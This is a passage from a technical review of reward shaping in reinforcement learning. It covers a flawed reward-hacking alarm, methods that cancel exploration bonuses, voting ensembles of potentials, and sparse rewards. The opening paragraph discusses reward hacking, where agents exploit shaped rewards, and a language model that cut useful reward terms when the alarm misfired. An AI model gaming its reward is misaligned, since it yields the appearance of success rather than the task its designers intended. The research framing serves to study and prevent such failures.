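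Their automatic diagnosis also raised false alarms. It reported reward hacking whenever the mean shaped reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, for one-time bonuses of 0.3 each, but hasn't yet found the goal would trigger this alarm. It earns 0.6 and never succeeds, even though it is making good progress. In a small test with three seeds, switching the alarm off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. On the running and hopping robots, which have no success criterion, the alarm went off every time, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A rising shaped reward with low success is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't establish reward hacking by itself.

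Short trial runs add to the problem. On KeyCorridor, the final success rate was 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, again with three seeds each.

### Converting a bonus into a safe one

When a useful bonus makes the wrong policy optimal, the designer may be able to keep the bonus and restore the correct optimum. Forbes and colleagues (2024) do this by taking the bonus back. Their first method gives each bonus as usual and subtracts all of them on the last step of the episode. Because later rewards are discounted, the amount subtracted for each bonus must grow by a factor of 1/γ per step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.1 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, the total subtracted on the last step is 0.1/0.81 + 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.235. Discounted to the start, this total exactly cancels the two bonuses.

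The return from any point in the episode then differs from the task's own return only by the bonuses already received but not yet deducted, which the agent's next action can't change. The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore also the best policy for the task. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but bonuses for keeping many options open generally don't.

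Taking the bonuses back at the end of an episode still distorts learning. If the bonuses are all positive, every episode ends with a large penalty, and the agent may learn to avoid places near the goal. Forbes and colleagues reduce this effect by first subtracting the average bonus from each one. They also propose a more general method that cancels each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

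They tested these methods on DoorKey-8×8 with a bonus for rarely visited cells. The table gives the results at γ = 0.995 with the largest bonus, where the optimum was most at risk. An untrained agent usually reaches the 640-step limit.

| Bonus | Average subtracted | Steps to converge | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Never | 635 |
| Unconverted | – | 6.07 million | 62 |
| Repaid at the end | No | Never | 635 |
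| Repaid at the end | Yes | 1.26 million | 51 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | No | 1.18 million | 38 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | Yes | 1.19 million | 38 |
| Repaid on the next step | No | 5.86 million | 36 |
| Repaid on the next step | Yes | 1.67 million | 38 |

With the unconverted bonus, the agent reached the goal but dawdled on the way to collect more of the bonus, a mild case of a wrong optimum. Taking back all the bonuses at the end corrected the optimum, but the agent still took 51 steps, presumably because it hadn't finished unlearning the early bonuses. Taking each bonus back after ten steps worked well in every setting tested. Taking it back at the next step was less reliable, and at γ = 0.99 the agent learned more slowly than one with no bonus. These figures seem to come from one training run per setting, each with 16 copies of the environment.

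In a second task, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 steps away. Q-learning without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, faster than with any bonus, converted or not. With an unconverted curiosity bonus, it took around 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Conversion limits the harm an unnecessary bonus does, but leaving out the bonus would have been better here.

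### Montezuma's Revenge

Conversion is most attractive where the agent can't succeed without a bonus, but the first conversion methods failed there. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores. The baseline was PPO with the curiosity bonus from random network distillation.

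Subtracting the bonus at the end of the episode failed. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a bonus from the first step is multiplied by about 4 × 10¹⁹ before it is subtracted. After one such penalty, the agent settled on standing still and never scored. Each version of this method was run only once, but the size of the multiplier leaves little doubt about the result. Subtracting the bonus on the next step worked best of the delays, but still did significantly worse than the unconverted bonus. Fading the bonus out, as PIES does with advice, worked well at first, but performance dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

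A new method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would make an action that is worse than average for the task look better than average, or the reverse. It needs separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonuses. Suppose that in some state the current policy can expect 0.5 from the task and 0.3 from bonuses, for a total of 0.8. One action is slightly worse for the task, worth 0.4, but it brings a bonus of 0.5 now and another 0.2 later. Its total of 1.1 would lead the agent to favor it, so ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.2, which brings the total to just under 0.8. If the immediate bonus had been 0.1, the total would have been 0.7 and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged. ADOPS also raises the bonus of an action that is good for the task but would look worse than average because it brings little novelty.

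This lets the agent keep some of its bonus permanently, which no potential-based conversion allows. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy if changing a single action would improve it. Early in training the estimates are poor, so one version, ADOPES, starts with the plain bonus and gradually phases in the correction.

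All three versions that Forbes and colleagues tested scored higher on average than the plain curiosity bonus, and clearly higher than the earlier conversions. Only ADOPES beat the plain bonus significantly (p = 0.038, 20 runs each), and that difference would not be significant after correcting for testing three versions. The evidence is good that ADOPS avoids the damage the earlier conversions do in this game, but weak that it improves on the plain bonus.

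### Learning from several potentials at once

A designer with several plausible potentials can avoid choosing between them. Adding them together is risky because they may cancel out in some states. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a separate learner on each potential, all from the same stream of experience. To choose an action, the shaped learners vote by ranking the options. With three actions, each learner gives two votes to its top-ranked action, one to the next and none to the last. Voting by rank keeps a large potential from outweighing a small one.

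The experiment used Mountain Car. One potential rewarded being further right, towards the goal, which gives the wrong guidance whenever the car has to back up to gain speed. Another rewarded height. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step, and the table gives average returns over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes.

| Potential | First fifth of training | Last fifth | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −785 | −185 | −336 |
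| Further right | −379 | −290 | −310 |
| Height | −594 | −182 | −283 |
| Both, by vote | −331 | −180 | −211 |

The misleading potential more than halved the steps per episode early on, but later left the agent about 105 steps per episode slower than it was without shaping. The optimum was correct throughout, so the problem lay in the course of learning. Poor exploration can't explain it, because the car moved at random throughout training, whatever the learners preferred. The potential must have distorted the value estimates, and 100 episodes weren't enough to correct them. The vote combined the early benefit of one potential with the late accuracy of the other.

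Harutyunyan and colleagues added a third potential, for speed, which performed best of the three. The vote matched or beat it at every stage except the last, where speed alone did better. A designer who doesn't know which potential is best therefore loses a little performance at the last stage by using the vote.

The method has a serious restriction, because its learners are guaranteed to converge only if the agent's behaviour stays fixed or changes slowly. Random driving occasionally gets the car out of the valley, but random moves will hardly ever open a locked door, which leaves the learners with no success to learn from. Voting also can't repair a wrong optimum, since several bad bonuses can lead to the same wrong choice.

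### Dropping the shaping

The simplest repair is to remove the shaping term and train on the task reward. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan et al., 2024) argues for this approach. The agent receives −1 on every step and the episode ends at the goal, so the best policy is the one that gets there fastest. Agents trained this way learned better policies than agents trained on dense rewards, and could even score higher on the dense reward itself. On four kinds of real robot, agents learned from scratch from camera images in two to three hours.

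With a step penalty, the optimal policy is the intended one as long as only reaching the goal ends the episode. If failure also ended it, the agent could avoid further penalties by failing early. The agent must also find the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues found that how often the untrained policy reaches the goal is a robust early sign of whether learning will succeed.

A designer can measure this rate before training by running the untrained agent with the time limit and action settings of the real run. If 300 untrained episodes contain no success, the hit rate is probably below 1%. Over 3,000 training episodes, an agent that learned nothing would still succeed by luck about 30 times at a rate of 1%, but most likely never at a rate of one in 100,000.

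Wang and colleagues' results fall on both sides of this line. On FourRooms, where the agent only has to reach a goal, unshaped agents did better than agents trained with any of the shaped rewards. On LavaGap, unshaped agents did about as well as those trained with the reward written by a person, and better than those trained with the language model's rewards. On a 5 by 5 version of DoorKey, unshaped agents succeeded 99.8% of the time, while agents trained with the language model's first reward functions succeeded 85.3% of the time.

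On DoorKey-8×8, unshaped agents succeeded only 2.3% of the time, and 4.7% with 50% more episodes, while agents trained with a human-written reward function solved the task every time. In the runs of Forbes and colleagues at γ = 0.995, the unshaped agent had still not learned the task after 10 million steps. Such an agent needs guidance, such as a one-time bonus for the key, starts closer to the goal, or recorded successes. Even guidance may not be enough in a harder task. In BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent must also move a ball out of the way before it can use the key, no reward that Wang and colleagues tried raised the success rate above 1%.
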